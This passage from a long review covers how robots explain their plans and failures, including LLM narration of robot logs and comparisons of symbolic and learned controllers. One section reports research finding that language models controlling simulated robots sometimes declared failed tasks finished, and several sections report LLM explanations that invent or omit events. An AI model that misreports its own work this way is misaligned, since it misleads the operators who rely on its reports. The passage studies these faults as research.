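| The AUV loses its position while mapping a structure | New goals: visit places where it can probably work out its position | Mapping cancelled; localisation error, standard risk; alternative plan on the way |
| It finds its position again | The planner returns to the unfinished goals | "AUV has been localised." |
| It springs a leak on the way to a rock | The fact "hardware stable" is no longer true, so the AUV has to surface, contact its base and undergo a repair | Navigation cancelled; water leak, high risk; alternative plan on the way |
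| The repair is complete | "Hardware stable" is true again, and the AUV goes on to the rock and the valve | "AUV has been repaired." |

Gavriilidis and colleagues call the response to the first failure "replanning" and the response to the leak "plan repair", which usually means keeping as much of the old plan as possible. The reports use the same wording for both, so an operator can tell that the plan is changing but not how much of the original mission will be kept.

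The reports also explain the cancellation better than they explain the new steps. After the leak, the operator reads that the AUV is moving to the surface and has to work out why. The reason is in the model, where the repair action requires a point on the surface, and PlanVerb's causal links could add it to the text. A failure missing from the library would be harder to report. Gavriilidis and colleagues demonstrate the reports on examples but do not test them with operators. The valve and the rock are part of their simulated scenario, while the missions in their real test area covered only mapping and exploration.

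### Choosing the two most useful steps

If a vehicle makes a new plan on board, the computer on shore doesn't have it, and the vehicle may be able to send only part of it. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, which Persiani and Hellström presented at a conference in 2022 and posted online in November 2025, describes a way they developed to choose that part. They had a warehouse robot in mind, but the method works on any PDDL plan.

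The robot keeps an estimate of what the user thinks it may be doing, in the form of possible goals, beliefs and plans with probabilities. It then looks for the set of actions, o, that maximises

log P(o | π) − log E[P(o | π′)]

Here π is the robot's real plan, and E is the average over the plans π′ that the user considers possible. The score is high for actions in the real plan that appear in few of the others. An action outside the real plan scores minus infinity, so the robot never reports it.

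Suppose, for illustration, that an operator considers four AUV plans equally likely, and that each plan is equally likely to yield a report of any action it contains.

| Reported action | Plans that contain it | Probability of the real plan afterwards | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave point 0 | 4 | 25% | 0 bits |
| Go to the wind turbines | 2 | 50% | 1 bit |
| Turn the valve | 1 | 100% | 2 bits |

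The program scores every combination of a given number of actions. A plan with 10 actions has 45 pairs, but one with 35 actions has 324,632 sets of five, so long plans would need a faster search.

Persiani and Hellström tested the method with ten people. In each of 12 scenarios, a robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. In half of the scenarios, it also had to recharge. The participants read the plan one action at a time and chose the robot's goal from three options or said they did not know. The actions appeared in plan order, in reverse order or with the most informative first.

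With the informative order, 85 per cent of predictions were correct after a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. Reaching that level took half the plan with reverse order and nearly all of it with plan order. Participants got their first correct answer significantly earlier with the informative order than with plan order (p = 0.0014) or reverse order (p = 0.04). Plan order is slower because plans for different goals often begin alike. For example, "I will navigate to the central corridor" is consistent with almost any goal, while "I will grab a red circle" rules out many of them.

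The setting suited the method. The participants knew the layout and the robot's possible actions, as the method assumes, and choosing from three goals is much easier than answering an open question. An AUV operator usually knows the goal already, having planned the mission. If the vehicle's estimate of the operator reflected this, the method would favour other actions, such as an unexpected repair. The participants answered questions only about goals, so the study did not test whether people would understand a detour sooner.

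Whether the user can follow the plan depends on how well the robot estimates what the user already knows. On an acoustic link that loses messages, an AUV might assume that the operator had received its report of a leak and leave the repair out of the next report. The operator would then see the vehicle heading for the surface and not know why.

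## Language models that write the account from a robot's logs

An AUV's software can report a leak because its designers listed leaks as a known failure and wrote text to describe them. For a failure nobody listed, someone has to read the log. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models for this, which can write about almost any record without templates. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026) rates interpreting telemetry and reconstructing missions as the strongest near-term use of these models, as long as people can review the results. It does not rate them as suitable for controlling a vehicle directly.

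Unlike a template, which can only produce sentences its designer foresaw, a language model can write sentences that the log doesn't support, and these will read as smoothly as the rest.

### How a dropped pot becomes a paragraph

Most of these systems record the robot's sensor data and plan events, summarize them in words or symbols, and pick out the relevant part. They put that part into a prompt, the text given to the language model, which then writes the account. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) publishes the prompts for a simulated robot that has to boil water, so a reader can follow one failure from start to finish. The robot fills a pot at the sink and drops it on the way to the stove.

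The recording contains colour and depth images, sound, the state of the gripper and the robot's actions. REFLECT converts the images into a scene graph, a list of objects with their states and relative positions. Fixed rules determine the positions. For example, the pot is "inside" the sink if more than half of the points measured on the pot lie within the sink's outline. A trained model compares each sound with a list of labels such as "something drops".

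A scene graph for every frame would be far too long for a prompt. REFLECT therefore keeps only the moments when the scene graph changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a subgoal. The program then goes through the subgoals in order and asks the language model whether the observations at the end of each one satisfy it. The model answers yes five times, up to the moment when the robot picks up the full pot. It answers no at 00:44, when the pot should be on the burner. These are the last entries in the record, slightly shortened:

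| Time | Action | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| 00:34 | Pick up pot | The pot is full of water and in the gripper |
| 00:36 | Move to fourth burner | The gripper is empty; the pot is empty and on the worktop; something drops |
| 00:42 | Move to fourth burner | The gripper is empty; all four burners are off |
| 00:44 | Put pot on fourth burner | The gripper is empty; all four burners are off |

The final prompt contains the task, the whole record up to 00:44, and a question about what happened and why. GPT-4, the language model that Liu and colleagues used, answered that the robot had tried to put down a pot it was no longer holding, because it had dropped the pot at 00:36.

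The record has no entry for the robot dropping the pot. The model correctly inferred the drop from a full gripper, a noise, and an empty gripper two seconds later. It left out that the pot was now standing empty on the worktop, which matters to anyone cleaning up the spilled water. It also could not determine why the pot had slipped, because the summary does not include grip strength. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that REFLECT is less effective for such failures of low-level control.

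If every subgoal succeeds but the task still fails, the program gives the model the plan, the goal and the final state instead. In another run, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner but turned on the second. The model found the mismatch and proposed turning off the second burner and turning on the fourth.

### Inventions, false causes and omissions

An account of the dropped pot could include an invented event, such as "I bumped into a chair and dropped the pot." It could also wrongly present a real event as a cause, as in "The water did not boil because I turned off the tap." The robot did turn off the tap, but only because the pot was full. Or the account could leave out something important. "I could not put the pot on the burner because my gripper was empty" is true but does not mention the drop.

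Each fault takes a different check to find. A person can catch an invented event by comparing the account with a complete log. That comparison will not expose the false cause, because the log does contain the tap. To rule out the tap as the cause, a person must either know how the controller chooses its actions or rerun the task with only the tap changed. Finding an omission requires a list of what the account should have contained.

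### Failures with a known cause

Liu and colleagues deliberately caused 100 failures in simulation and collected 30 more with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. Three people judged whether each of REFLECT's explanations matched the known cause, and the majority decided. The table gives the percentage of explanations judged correct. "Execution" means that an action went wrong, and "planning" means that the plan itself was wrong.

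| Method | Simulated, execution | Simulated, planning | Real, execution | Real, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFLECT | 88.4 | 84.2 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| Without sound | – | – | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| Only the end of each subgoal | 76.7 | 71.9 | 56.3 | 71.4 |
| Summary written by the language model | 55.8 | 57.9 | 37.5 | 64.3 |

In simulation, REFLECT received perfect information about objects and their states, so those figures mainly measure its reasoning. With the real arm, perception errors lowered the scores. The real execution results correspond to 11 correct explanations and 15 correct times out of 16 cases, so in at least four cases REFLECT correctly identified when the failure happened but not why.

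The last row shows that omissions can begin in the summary. When the summary came from a language model instead of the fixed rules, it omitted facts that the explanation needed. In one run, the robot could not pick up an egg because the fridge was closed. The model's summary included the attempt and the empty gripper but not the closed fridge, so the explanation left it out too.

Liu and colleagues also had a language model plan a correction. Its plans led to success in 79 per cent of the simulated execution failures when the prompt included REFLECT's explanation, compared with 42 per cent without it. This is good evidence that the explanations usually identified real causes, since a plan that addresses the wrong cause will often fail.

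A person steered the real arm by remote control, following a written plan. The explanations could therefore be right about the dropped pot or the closed fridge, but the arm had no controller of its own whose choices they could describe faithfully.

### Narrating while the robot works

*I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents RONAR, a system developed at the University of Washington that also describes uneventful parts of a task. RONAR ran on Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, during four household jobs such as putting a cup in the sink. Its prompts include the visible objects, joint positions and the history of the plan. Users can choose short alerts, a plain description or a debugging version with all the numbers.

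For each selected moment *t*, the program generates a narration

n(t) = LLM(N(t−1), s(t) | m)

where N(t−1) contains all the earlier narrations, s(t) is the new summary and m is the chosen level of detail. The earlier text helps the model avoid repeating itself. It could also carry a mistake forward, because the model reads its own earlier sentence alongside the new data.

RONAR selects a moment when the movement in the camera image and the joints has added up to a set threshold, or when the planner changes state. Wang and colleagues checked how many failures occurred within 1.5 seconds of a selected moment. These are the results at the threshold they used:

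| Basis for selection | Moments kept per run | Failures captured |
|---|---|---|
| None (every frame) | 1,018 | 100% |
| Camera and joints | 22 | 19% |
| Changes in the planner's state | 12 | 57% |
| All three | 30 | 62% |

The planner's 12 changes of state captured three times as many failures as 22 moments chosen from sensor data. A written plan therefore helps even a system that needs no templates, because it marks the moments worth describing. Still, 38 per cent of failures had no selected moment nearby. Later entries may show the consequences of these failures, but if they don't, no language model can include the failures in its account.

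The accuracy test did not include this loss, because the model received the moment of failure in its input. Experts compared its explanations with labels written by experts, but the paper does not specify whether they were the same people. RONAR scored about 11 per cent higher than REFLECT. However, Stretch has no microphone, so REFLECT had to run without sound. In REFLECT's own tests, removing sound had lowered its score on execution failures by 19 percentage points.

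Wang and colleagues then asked 24 people to rate narrations of three pictures. RONAR averaged 4.50 out of 5 overall, and a language model given the raw data without summaries averaged 4.13. In one published example, a model given raw data and images wrote that the robot had "opened" the microwave, citing the completed stage "NAVIGATE_TO_OPEN_MICROWAVE". The robot had only driven to the microwave and located it. The model had apparently treated the stage's name as a record of what had happened. A reader can check little of the text against a picture of a robot beside a microwave. Participants gave that method's narrations 4.06 for informativeness.

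RONAR's own text for the same scene includes "there are no other objects detected nearby, ensuring a clear path", while REFLECT's version lists two cabinets. An empty list of nearby objects does not guarantee a clear path, because RONAR removes distant objects from its summaries and an object detector can miss things.

In another test, participants had to find the time and cause of four failures. In one, Stretch's arm hit a chair out of the camera's view, and most people thought the robot could not find the sink. RONAR's narration included the fact that the arm was extended and a warning of an obstruction. People worked faster with the narrated display than with plain video. Graphs of all the sensor readings did not make them more accurate.

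### A language model with an ontology behind it

RONAR's model has to interpret distances and joint angles, so it has many chances to make mistakes. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) gives its language model much less to interpret. The model rewrites ACXON's comparisons, which follow from logical rules but are long and clumsy.

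Their robot arm and a person inspected trays of 12 metal cases for solid-state drives. If the robot was unsure about a case, it left it for the person to check. A program used recordings of 18 runs to calculate the number of inspections, the total time and a "cost", the number of times the robot was unsure. The ontology's rules then compared the runs, as they had compared the plans for tea and cola.

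The ontology also classifies each run as typical or atypical. For each quality, the program finds the narrowest range that contains at least 68 per cent of the 18 values, which means at least 13. A run is typical only if all three of its values are within their ranges. This method avoids setting limits by hand, but unless some durations are equal, five of the 18 runs will have an atypical duration even if they all took nearly the same time.

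The prompt asks the model for a version that is shorter, uses easier language and keeps the meaning. The model may reorder, merge or drop facts, and no later step checks the result. A user can then reply, for instance, "Make the explanation shorter." This is what happened to the facts in the published example:

| Facts from the ontology | First explanation | Shorter explanation |
|---|---|---|
| X is cheaper, shorter, faster and better than Y | Kept | Kept |
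| X took 28.20 and Y took 40.35 | Kept, with "time units" added | Kept, with "units" |
| X had 12 tasks and Y had 18 | Kept | Kept |
| X cost 0 and Y cost 3 | Kept | Kept |
| X is typical and Y is atypical | Kept | Only "X is typical" |

Neither explanation says anything false, but the second leaves out a fact. The more serious gap comes from the ontology's narrative, which does not explain what "cost" means. A factory worker who reads that a run "costs 3" will probably think of money or energy and not realise that the robot asked for help three times. Three second inspections should also have brought the total to 15 tasks, not 18, and the text does not account for the other three. The language model did not have the facts to explain either point.

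Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared all 153 possible pairs of runs at ACXON's three levels of detail, using an open model with 20 billion parameters.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, ACXON | 28 | 742 | 1,789 |
| Words, with language model | 19 | 105 | 132 |
| Readability, ACXON | 87.0 | 67.6 | 48.2 |
| Readability, with language model | 86.3 | 80.7 | 84.6 |
| Similarity to ACXON's text (maximum 1) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

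Higher readability scores mean shorter words and sentences. The difference in readability at level 1 was not significant. At level 3, the rewriting makes the text usable by cutting the listening time from about 12 minutes, which hardly anyone would sit through, to less than one.

The evidence for correctness is much weaker. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues conclude that the explanations preserve the meaning, but their similarity score only compares how often each word occurs in the two texts. "Run X is faster than run Y" and "Run Y is faster than run X" would get the maximum score of 1 because they contain the same words. At level 3, the model removed 93 per cent of the words, and nobody counted how many facts it removed. Because the ontology stores its facts as triples, a program could check each number and comparison in an explanation against the triples and list any that the explanation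 omits.

The researchers tested only one follow-up request, for a shorter text. It roughly halved the length of the explanations at levels 2 and 3 and lowered their similarity scores by 0.05 and 0.08. They expect users could also ask for details the first explanation left out, such as the actual costs. That should work for anything in ACXON's text. If a worker asked why the robot was unsure about a particular case, the text would contain no answer, so the model's reply would either state this or be made up.

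The researchers found one explanation that ran to 941 words and was harder to read than ACXON's version. They recommend that others inspect the output for their own tasks. An explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds to generate. No users took part in the evaluation.

### Answers checked against planted faults

Many robots already produce text logs because they run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), software whose programs exchange messages and write status lines. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) cites 2023 work by González-Santamarta and colleagues on explaining a robot's behaviour from its log files. In 2024, Sobrín-Hidalgo and others from the same group described a system that retrieves log entries and uses a language model to answer questions about them. They tested it only on navigation.

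*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method more strictly. The researchers set up 20 situations on a TIAGo home robot, for example by blocking its path, plugging in its charger or inserting a faulty plan. They used three versions of each task and asked three questions about each run, which gave 180 explanations per method. Three of the researchers, who did not know which method had produced each explanation, checked whether it contained the true cause and whether it contained anything false.

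One method gives a single language model all the logs and settings, much as Sobrín-Hidalgo's system does. HEXAR, the researchers' own method, has a separate explainer for each part of the robot. The navigation explainer reads filtered ROS logs, and the explainer for asking people for help uses the causal search developed for behaviour trees. If a skill has failed or the plan is invalid, the program selects the matching explainer; otherwise, a language model selects one. A third method runs all the explainers and uses a language model to combine their answers.

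The published percentages allow a finer breakdown, accurate to within a point or two:

| Explanation contains | HEXAR | All explainers combined | One model, all logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true cause and nothing false | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| The true cause and something false | 4% | 25% | 7% |
| Something false and not the true cause | 3% | 7% | 21% |
| Neither | Under 1% | 1% | 6% |

When all the explainers contributed, a quarter of the explanations named the true cause but added something false. In one case, the robot could not drive because it was charging. The combined explanation said so but added that "my plan was incorrect", although the plan was fine. A test that checked only for the true cause would have passed this explanation. The single model missed the cause more often, and when it did, it usually gave false information instead of just leaving the cause out.

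HEXAR was also the fastest, taking 1.7 seconds per answer compared with 7.9 for the single model. But the researchers matched every situation to one part of the robot, which suits HEXAR because it consults one explainer. If a navigation error and a planning error occurred together, HEXAR as they set it up would probably report only one. All the methods used the small model phi4, so a current model might do better with the full logs.

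Love and colleagues counted inventions and false causes together, but at least their test could catch both. The evaluations differ a good deal in this respect:

| Evaluation | Invented event | False cause | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFLECT: comparison with the known cause | Only if it affects the judgement of the cause | Yes | Only if the cause is missing |
| RONAR: comparison with expert labels | Only if it affects the judgement of the cause | Yes | Only if the cause is missing |
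| RONAR: ratings of narrations | Only if the picture contradicts it | No | Hardly |
| Ontology: word counts | Hardly | No | Lowers the score, but does not show what is missing |
| HEXAR: planted faults | Yes | Yes | Only if the cause is missing |

Researchers sometimes use a language model as a judge to save work or reduce bias. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), an author and a language model each labelled a robot's replies by comparing them with expected answers written in advance. The accuracy figures are averages of the two sets of labels. This comparison can't show whether the expected answers match what the controller did.

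### When the log is wrong

An account that follows its log exactly will still be false if the log is wrong. *From Language to Action* (2026) describes language models controlling simulated robots. The researchers checked the state of the simulated world after a model declared a task finished, and found that models sometimes treated failed tasks as successes. If a program logged such an error as fact and a second model narrated the log, the second model would repeat the error without inventing anything.

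Camera images could expose such an error, but the text may influence how a model interprets them. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) reports an experiment in which models that process images and text judged from camera frames how a robot's task was going. The researchers added a log entry stating that the robot was making progress, that it was losing ground, or only that the camera had recorded the frames. As the title states, the entries swayed the judgements. The researchers also tried prompting the models to describe the visible changes first and to trust the frames wherever the log contradicted them.

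The R5 would pose the same problem on a smaller scale, since its log may record a passing dog as "Detect Human: success". A language model could turn that into "I found a person and flashed my lights to greet them." The sensor has mistaken a dog for a person and the model has invented the greeting, but someone who has only the sentence can't tell the sensor's error from the model's.

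## Symbolic and learned controllers compared on the same task

A robot's log is useful only if the robot can do its job. To find out how much a plan with named steps reduces or improves a robot's skill, researchers have to run a symbolic and a learned controller on the same task. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, did this with medicine bottles in 2019, and a group at Tufts University did it with a stacking puzzle in 2026.

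### Opening medicine bottles by grammar and by touch

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a two-armed Baxter robot to open bottles with safety caps. The task depends on doing the right steps in the right order and on forces that a camera can't detect. A video of someone opening such a bottle shows the twist but not the push that releases the lock.

People demonstrated the task 64 times while wearing a glove with 26 force sensors. They used a bottle with an ordinary cap (29 demonstrations), one with a cap that must be pushed and twisted (23), and one with a cap that must be pinched at certain points (12). The researchers divided the recordings into labelled actions such as "grasp", "push", "twist" and "pull".

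A program then derived an action grammar from the labels. The grammar treats an action as a word and a complete attempt as a sentence. Some of its rules put steps in a fixed order, and others offer alternatives with a probability for each. The program looks for the grammar G that gives a high value to

p(G | X) ∝ e^(−α‖G‖) × ∏ p(xᵢ | G)

where X is the set of demonstrated sequences xᵢ, ‖G‖ is the size of the grammar and α is a constant. The formula favours small grammars that make the demonstrated sequences probable. Nobody wrote this plan by hand, but its vocabulary still came from people. To act, the symbolic controller picks the next action at random, using the probabilities that the grammar gives after the actions so far. It ignores what the gripper feels.

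The touch model is a neural network that ignores everything before the current action. Because a hand and a gripper give different readings, two parts of the network convert them to a common form. The first compresses 80 readings of the demonstrator's forces and finger positions into eight numbers. The second converts the robot's four readings (three forces and the gripper's position) into the eight numbers that would represent the same touch by a human hand. A third part takes these numbers and the current action and gives a probability for each possible next action.

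The combined controller uses a parser, a program that checks sequences against a grammar. At each step it chooses

a*ₜ₊₁ = arg max p(aₜ₊₁ | a₀:ₜ, fₜ, G)

which is the most probable next action given the actions so far (a₀:ₜ), the current touch readings (fₜ) and the grammar. In one worked example, the grammar alone gives "push" a probability of 0.6 after a grasp and "pinch" 0.4. With the sensor data included, the scores become 0.060 for "grasp, push" and 0.119 for "grasp, pinch", so the parser follows up the pinch first. A sequence that breaks the grammar scores zero however well it fits the touch readings.

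### Which controller opened more bottles

The robot tried each of five bottles 31 times. Two of the bottles were new to it, one with an ordinary cap and one with a push-and-twist lock of a different shape and size. The combined controller did best on every bottle. Across all five, it beat the grammar alone (χ² = 10.09, p = 0.0015) and the touch model alone (χ² = 13.01, p < 0.001). The grammar and the touch model did not differ significantly (p = 0.72).

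Edmonds and colleagues plot the success rates in a bar chart but do not state them in the text. If the tests pooled 155 attempts for each controller, the chi-squared values correspond to an advantage of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, or somewhat less if nearly all the attempts succeeded or nearly all failed.

The grammar and the touch model performed about equally well overall, but their results differed widely between bottles. The grammar did slightly better on the ordinary cap, where the main difficulty is getting the steps in the right order. The touch model did better on the pinch cap, because the robot has to feel whether it has gripped the right points. On the new bottles, which produce different forces, the touch model did much worse. The grammar did about as well as before, because the sequence "push, twist, pull" stays the same when the cap is a different size.

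### Which displays raised trust and prediction

The researchers then showed the robot to 150 students, 30 in each of five groups. Everyone watched the same two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing. Four of the groups also received an explanation. One group saw the grammar display, which showed the planned sequence of actions as the robot carried it out. Another saw the touch display, which showed the forces on the gripper in colours from green to red. A third saw both displays, and a fourth read a short summary after each video, such as a list of the key actions.

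The students rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new run without any explanation, and after each action they chose the next one from eight options. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations*, give these averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Explanation | Trust (0–100) | Correct predictions |
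|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 (16.8) | 48% (18) |
| Touch display | 75.7 (16.2) | 54% (23) |
| Grammar display | 81.9 (17.4) | 64% (23) |
| Both displays | 82.6 (17.5) | 64% (20) |
| Written summary | 70.1 (22.7) | 59% (22) |

The grammar display raised both scores significantly, alone or with the touch display. The touch display made no significant difference to either score and added almost nothing to the grammar display, although touch was essential for opening the harder bottles. The part of a controller that helps people understand a robot may therefore not be the part that matters most for difficult tasks.

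The evidence is stronger for prediction than for trust. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, so a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The two gains in prediction meet that threshold (p = 0.002 with both displays and 0.004 with the grammar alone), but none of the differences in trust does.

Prediction is also a better test of understanding than the R5 questionnaires, in which people could copy labels from the screen. Here the display was off, and every group had the names of the actions in front of it. But the robot repeats much the same cycle of grasping, pushing, twisting and letting go, and the new run used the same bottle. A student could have done well by remembering the order without understanding why the robot pushes rather than pinches.

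The written summary improved prediction (p = 0.036) but not trust. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that an explanation should be symbolic and closely timed to the robot's movements. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of timing, because the summary was also shorter, less detailed, in prose, and written by the researchers.

All groups watched the same runs, so the display made people trust the robot more without making it more capable. Whether a trust rating of 82 was more accurate than 72 depends on how often the robot could open that particular bottle. The display may also have been an incomplete account of the robot's choices. If the robot was using the combined controller, the grammar display left out the touch readings, and people trusted the robot just as much without seeing them.

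### The Towers of Hanoi

In the Tufts comparison, the learned controller was a much larger network and had to do the whole task alone. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a tower one piece at a time and may never put a larger piece on a smaller one. A simulated Franka Panda arm played it with blocks on three platforms. Three blocks take seven moves, and four take 15.

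The learned controller was π0, an open-weight vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. The researchers trained it further on 300 demonstrations. Half were complete games with three of the four blocks, and the others started from random legal positions. One version received the single command "Play Towers of Hanoi". Another received a separate command for each step, such as "Pick the blue block", from a planner that always had the best solution.

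The neuro-symbolic controller (one that combines symbols with neural networks) trained on only 50 demonstrations, each of a single pick and place. It never saw a game. It works as follows:

1. A program arranges the demonstrated states and the moves between them in a graph, using labels that people supplied.
2. A solver works out a PDDL domain from the graph.
3. A standard planning program searches that domain for a sequence of actions that completes the game.
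4. An image detector estimates where the blocks are, and a small neural network trained for each action moves the arm.

It is therefore a layered architecture with learned skills. The camera images and arm readings were the same for all the controllers.

| | Neuro-symbolic | π0, one command | π0, guided by planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours 26 minutes | 39 hours 42 minutes |
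| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Success, single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Success, three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success, four blocks (not in training) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |
| Energy per four-block attempt | 1.44 kJ | 5.77 kJ | 4.96 kJ |

The difference in data is larger than it appears in the first row, because the 150 complete games alone contain more than 1,000 moves. The paper's results table lists 50 test episodes for each setting, but 95 per cent of 50 is 47.5, so some of the figures must come from a different number of runs.

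### How much of the difference is planning

More reliable grasping and placing accounts for at least as much of the three-block gap between 95 and 34 per cent as better planning does. A controller that completes 99 per cent of single moves would get through seven in a row about 93 per cent of the time, and one that completes 87 per cent would do so about 38 per cent of the time, which is close to the actual results. The moves were not really independent, because π0 often failed early and usually finished if it got past the fourth of the 14 steps. Still, the calculation agrees with Duggan and colleagues' observation that π0 mostly failed because it repeatedly missed its target, not because it lost track of the order.

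The four-block game is a better test of planning. With three blocks, the first one goes to the right-hand platform, but with four it has to go to the middle. The version of π0 with one command put the first block on the right, as in the games it had trained on. The neuro-symbolic controller needed no new training, because its planner could search the same domain with one more block.

The planner-guided version received the correct command to place the block in the middle, but the arm still headed for the right. Blocks landed in the middle only when the gripper happened to drop them on the way. The training games seem to have influenced the movement more than the command did. A display connected to that planner would have shown anyone relying on it the correct step throughout, even while the arm was moving to the wrong place.

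Duggan and colleagues were surprised that guidance made π0 worse, because earlier work on the model had found that dividing a task into steps helped. They suggest that the wide variety of examples for each type of command made the model's movements less precise. Combining a plan with a vision-language-action model can also help. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns the instruction into a list of simple steps, tracks which one the robot has reached, and trains the model to base its movements on the current step. This raised the success rate on a real robot from 40 to 60 per cent.

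Several choices may have favoured the neuro-symbolic controller. Its data included which moves between states were possible, which π0 had to infer from the games, and it had a separate detector for block positions. π0's training software applied a conversion meant for a different kind of movement data, although Duggan and colleagues checked that switching it off did not change the overall pattern. The game also has a few exact rules, which a planner can fully exploit.

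Duggan and colleagues trained π0 only on demonstrations, but practice can greatly improve a model's performance. In *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026), a vision-language-action model fine-tuned on demonstrations succeeded in 31.9 per cent of attempts at six simulated handling tasks. After reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and is rewarded for success, it succeeded in 90.0 per cent. Similar practice might bring π0's success rate on single moves close to 99 per cent, but practising with only three blocks might not teach it to play with four.

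### What the energy figures cover

Training π0 took about 19 kilowatt-hours, roughly 80 times as much energy as the 0.25 kilowatt-hours for the neuro-symbolic controller. During play, π0 used about ten times as much energy in the three-block game. The gap looks smaller with four blocks because π0 got stuck early, and the researchers stopped a run when the robot had made no progress for 750 time steps. Energy per completed game, calculated by dividing the energy per run by the success rate, is a more useful figure. In the three-block game, it was about 0.9 kilojoules for the neuro-symbolic controller and 23 kilojoules for π0 with one command.

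The neuro-symbolic controller saved energy mainly because it ran without a graphics processor. The computer drew about 19 watts when running this controller and 115 when running π0. Even 19 watts is a lot compared with what the R5's small processor board draws. The measurements cover one computer, including its idle power, and leave out the arm, which existed only in simulation. They also leave out the developers' original training of π0. Including it would widen the gap, although the energy it took is shared among everyone who uses the model.

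Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* rounds the share of training energy to 1 per cent. In it, Matthias Scheutz, who leads the group, says that the system can apply rules "that limit the amount of trial and error during learning". That can't explain the result in this experiment, because both controllers learned by imitating demonstrations, not by trial and error. The smaller networks and shorter demonstrations are a more likely reason.

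Duggan and colleagues also asked three general models that process images and text to write the plan from pictures of the start and the goal. GPT-5 gave the best solution in 84 per cent of cases and an invalid one in the rest, taking about a minute each time. The other two, both small open models, never produced a valid plan. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Ordinary objects on a real table

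A planner's advantage extends beyond puzzles in simulation. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system that needs no robot training data. The system takes one stereo picture of the table. Ready-made vision models estimate distances, outline the objects and suggest grasps. A model that handles images and text converts the instruction into a symbolic goal. For example, "Serve peanut butter crackers on each tray" becomes the condition that one packet is on the left tray and the other on the right. A planner then lists possible sequences of steps, which may include moving a drinks can that blocks the crackers, and looks for movements that avoid collisions.

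Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP with a version of π0.5, the successor to π0, trained on 350 hours of demonstrations with the same type of arm. An outside team ran one of the real-world comparisons. On average, TiPToP succeeded more often and finished sooner. A separate benchmark covered nine pick-and-place tasks, with 9,000 attempts in total. In five of the tasks, TiPToP beat every learned model that had not trained on similar data. Shen and colleagues name only one task in which it also beat the models that had trained on such data.

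When developers can collect data that closely match the job, a learned controller may well do better than TiPToP even at picking and placing, which TiPToP was built for.

### Kitchens and bedrooms nobody prepared

Learned control has gone furthest beyond written plans in unfamiliar homes. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested their model in three real homes that were not in its training data. Two-armed robots on wheels put dishes in the sink, things in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Most tasks took two to five minutes. The robots can also make beds and hang up towels, and cleaning a whole kitchen or bedroom takes them 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers scored each task by the average share of steps completed over ten trials, and report that the robots succeeded consistently in each home.

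The training data included about 400 hours of household work by mobile robots in about 100 homes, but 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other robots and web images. Results improved as the researchers increased the number of homes from 3 to 104. With 104, the model did about as well in the mock test homes as a version that had trained in them.

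Black and colleagues did not run a planner in the same rooms, so this is not a direct comparison. They point out that systems with grasp prediction and planning already work in new homes for limited jobs such as picking up objects. They claim that such systems do not extend easily to everything a household robot may have to do, and there are good reasons to believe this.

Cloth is the clearest case. TiPToP's condition "on" is enough for a packet of crackers on a tray, but a blanket is on the bed whether it is spread out or in a heap. An engineer would have to define "made" and write a program that recognises it from a picture. The planner would also have to predict the effect of each pull. When the robot moves a rigid box 20 centimetres, the whole box moves 20 centimetres, but a blanket may stretch, fold or catch on the bedpost, and the next step depends on which happens. By default, TiPToP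 represents an object as a simple solid shape wrapped around its visible points, which leaves out the folds that a robot making a bed would have to grasp.

This version of TiPToP also looks at the scene only once, then carries out the whole plan without looking again. π0.5 keeps receiving camera images and sends new movement targets 50 times a second, so it can respond when a cloth slips. The R5 shows that planning doesn't have to rely on a single look, but a planner that looks more often still needs a name for what it sees.

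Physical contact raises a similar problem. According to *ICRA2025 DoorBot* (2025), methods that plan a movement in advance often can't cope with the different handles and hinges on real doors. The paper's layered controller adjusts to the forces it senses, and it succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts to open 20 unfamiliar doors. As with the medicine bottles, the solution was to keep choosing steps and to use touch in carrying them out.

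### What each side costs

Critics say that written plans take engineering time, contain only what their designers named, and fail when sensor readings are wrong. The objections to learned controllers are that they need a great deal of data and computing, and that nobody can read their decisions. Researchers have measured some of these drawbacks and only asserted others.

| Cost | What the studies report | Measured? |
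|---|---|---|
| Engineering time for plans | A week for the R5's plan; under an hour to set up TiPToP on a supported robot | Reported, but never compared with the time a learned controller takes |
| Fixed vocabulary | The bottle grammar can't produce new actions; a new TiPToP skill needs new conditions, an action description and a controller | No; it follows from the design |
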